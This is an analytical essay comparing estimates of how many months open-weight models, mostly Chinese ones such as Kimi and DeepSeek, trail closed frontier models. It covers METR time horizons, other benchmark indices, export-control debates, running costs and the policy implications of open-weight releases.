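Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes, just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes and well below o3's 92 minutes. It lagged by 6.7 months if measured from the release of o3, the first closed model to match it, or 8.4 months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most recent record-setting model it beat. The corresponding lags for R1-0528 were 5.7 and 7.2 months, so the best Chinese model METR tested in November was, if anything, slightly further behind than the best one in June.

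Kimi also trailed the leading closed models on METR's 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) listed 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5, both longer than Kimi's. Kimi's gain over R1-0528's 31 minutes was still real progress, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks longer than about half an hour get steadily harder for AI as their length increases.

METR's list shows no other Chinese model between then and May 2026. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. When it moved to its enlarged task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It said it left out models because they were no longer available, needed big changes to the scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. The last reason probably fits the DeepSeek and Qwen models best, since anyone can still download them.

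By May 2026, METR was also warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so even with a new result for a Chinese model, it would have been hard to say how far ahead the best closed models were.

### Other estimates of the lag

Several other groups have estimated the lag for newer models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for cybersecurity. A separate 2026 analysis pooled 17 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

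| Estimate | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's data | Kimi K2 Thinking | Private software tasks | 6.7–8.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own test runs | About 8 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Best available | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Best available | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
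| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |

Most of these methods agree about R1. Raschka put it 130 days behind, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. The same pair gives a lag of 4.3 months in METR's June data. The 17-benchmark analysis found that, on both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release and had grown since. METR's 50% horizons suggest the same trend.

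WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gave a less favourable result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 post by the people who run the benchmark, reported that R1 had not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models. R1-0528 came closer but fell short of o1. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had closed the gap. The post called its conclusions tentative because they rested on very little data.

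### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from whether the test questions are public. A developer can train on public questions by accident or adjust a model until it does well on them, and the 17-benchmark analysis suggested that open-weight developers do more of this. Private tests largely remove that advantage, but they have their own bias because they depend on outside hosts, which may serve open-weight models badly. The true gap could therefore lie between the public and private figures.

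Raschka and the 17-benchmark analysis also count the months differently. Raschka counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights come out to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The 17-benchmark analysis sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open-weight models took to cross each one after a closed model had.

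Suppose that closed models pass 50% in January and reach 58% in June, and that the best open-weight model then jumps from 45% to 57% in October. Raschka's method gives a lag of four months, because a closed model first reached 57% in June. The threshold method gives a lag of nine months at 50% and four months at 55%, for an average of 6.5 months. Both answers are reasonable. Raschka's method measures how old the new model's abilities are, while the threshold method measures how long users of open-weight models had to wait for each improvement.

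The lag also depends on the date used to measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October, and counting from that date would make the lag 52 days. Epoch AI averages the lag over many months, so its figure includes the waits between releases.

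The choice of benchmarks can change the ranking even when the same company does the testing. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On the Progress Index, it was level with Fable 5.1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once closed models score near the top of an old test, the test can't measure their later gains, and the gap between open and closed models looks smaller than it is.

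Test settings also differ. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for GPT-5.5. The test's organisers had measured 85% for GPT-5.5. Comparing CAISI's DeepSeek score with the organisers' scores for closed models would exaggerate the gap.

These figures do not suggest that the gap is closing steadily. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in an earlier estimate and at four months for 2026. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks, but Raschka put K3's lag at release at 95 days. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extrapolated the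 shrinking gap on an Artificial Analysis index and forecast that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found them 93 days behind on that date.

The most relevant estimates for the kind of work METR tests come from private benchmarks and METR's own later data. They put the lag at roughly 7 to 10 months, a little longer than METR found for the DeepSeek models in 2025. The general indices are better evidence of how the models compare across many uses.

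### Who has used METR's results?

The 17-benchmark analysis drew directly on METR's data on Chinese models. So did louismegatron, a forum user who argued that Chinese models could match the leading US ones on METR's tasks if they were run twice, and would still cost less.

The best-known policy arguments discuss the lag in general terms. Amodei's essay on export controls came out before any of METR's three reports. The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 argued broadly for American open-weight models without relying on a particular estimate of the lag. Readers can still use METR's findings to check such arguments.

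### Export controls

Amodei argued that a US lead was worth protecting. He expected the most powerful AI systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and he thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many. Only the United States and its allies might then have such systems, at least temporarily. He did not regard V3 as evidence that the controls had failed. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so he would have expected a cheaper model that nearly matched older US ones. He also wrote that many of DeepSeek's chips were types that the US had not banned, or had banned only after they shipped.

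Critics of the controls cite the same lag as evidence against them. They argue that if a Chinese company can come within months of the US leaders while the controls are in force, and then give its model away, the controls have not kept the technology out of China. In their view, the controls mainly impose costs on US chipmakers and encourage China to build its own chips.

METR's results support the claim that the US had a lead. They also show that a few months can matter a lot when progress is fast. The longest horizon more than doubled in the four months between o1 and o3, so the gap in what the models can do can widen even if the lag in months stays constant.

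METR's results can't show whether chips explain the lead. Every open-weight model in its three reports was Chinese, and every closed model in the June comparison was American, so the effect of being Chinese can't be separated from the effect of being open-weight. Raschka's figures suggest that the distinction matters. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at its release, much further than Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon isn't subject to the export controls on China. Chinese companies' models also differed widely under the same controls, with DeepSeek-V3 far ahead of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B.

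METR estimated that models at R1's level cost 5 to 28 times less to run than the closed models they matched, which gives some support to the critics' claim about cheap near-equivalents. At Amodei's fourfold annual rate, running costs would have fallen by a factor of only about 1.6 in the four months between o1-preview and R1. But the estimate compares R1 with models of similar ability, and the leading closed models were better. It also measures the cost of running a model, whereas the controls are mainly meant to limit how much computing power China has for training and using AI. A US company that hosts R1 can run it on chips that China can't buy, so a low price there is weak evidence of whether the controls worked.

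Low running costs would matter more if users could make up for a weaker model by running it many times. This was louismegatron's argument. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

$$r = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

METR's fitted curve for R1 predicts about 35% success on a one-hour task. If attempts are independent, two would give a 58% chance of at least one success. On an eight-hour task, where one attempt succeeds about 10% of the time, five attempts would give a 41% chance and 28 would give 95%. On that assumption, spending R1's cost savings on more attempts would greatly increase its chance of success.

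However, the assumption that attempts are independent is wrong. In a comment under *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, the forum user withdrew the argument after looking at METR's results task by task. Beyond a certain task length, Kimi almost always failed, even on tasks that the leading US models could complete, so repeated attempts would mostly fail too. When one of several attempts does succeed, someone still has to identify it, which is easy with an automatic test and much harder without one.

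Prices have also moved closer together since 2025. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. A model with a lower price per token can lose that advantage if it uses more tokens on a task. Other comparisons are more favourable to open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that found Chinese models "drastically cheaper".

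Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed and open-weight models can both persist. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open-weight models then make those tasks much cheaper. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argued that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, and he criticised the simple story that China is sure to catch up. METR's data fit the first part of this account, since the DeepSeek models kept improving without reaching the leaders, but the data can't settle the economic question.

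### Open-weight models

A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a user who misuses it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. People who worry about open-weight releases therefore see the lag as a warning period. If a closed model is good at cyberattacks, governments and companies have some months to strengthen their defences before anyone can download an equally capable model. Barry estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, which is the closest measure of that warning period for a single dangerous ability.

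METR's data support this argument, but R1's lag of only about four months suggests that planning around the average would be unwise. Further training by users could also shorten the lag.

The warning is useful only if someone tests the closed model promptly, as METR did with o1-preview and o3. METR's results for the Chinese models came later: 48 days after release for V3, 44 for R1, 30 for R1-0528 and 13 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The weights were public by then, so the findings could inform people's defences but not the decision to release.

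The opposing argument is that an open-weight model adds little risk if closed models can already do the same things. METR found that V3 and R1 had no significant dangerous autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models, which supports this argument for early 2025. The open-weight models could still have added some risk, because companies could monitor how people used the closed ones. The finding also can't be assumed to hold for the much stronger open-weight models of 2026.

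Moonshot treated one of those models as a possible danger. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. The account comes from Moonshot's own launch post, and nobody outside the company could check its numbers before the release.

Supporters of US open-weight models also make an argument about influence. The *AI Action Plan* held that open-weight models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States should therefore have leading ones. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, warned that the US bet on frontier models may be losing out to cheaper, open ones. Raschka's figures put the best US open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one, which supports the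 concern. METR's three reports neither support nor undermine it, because they included no US open-weight model. A US release might reduce reliance on Chinese developers, but its developer could not recall the weights either.
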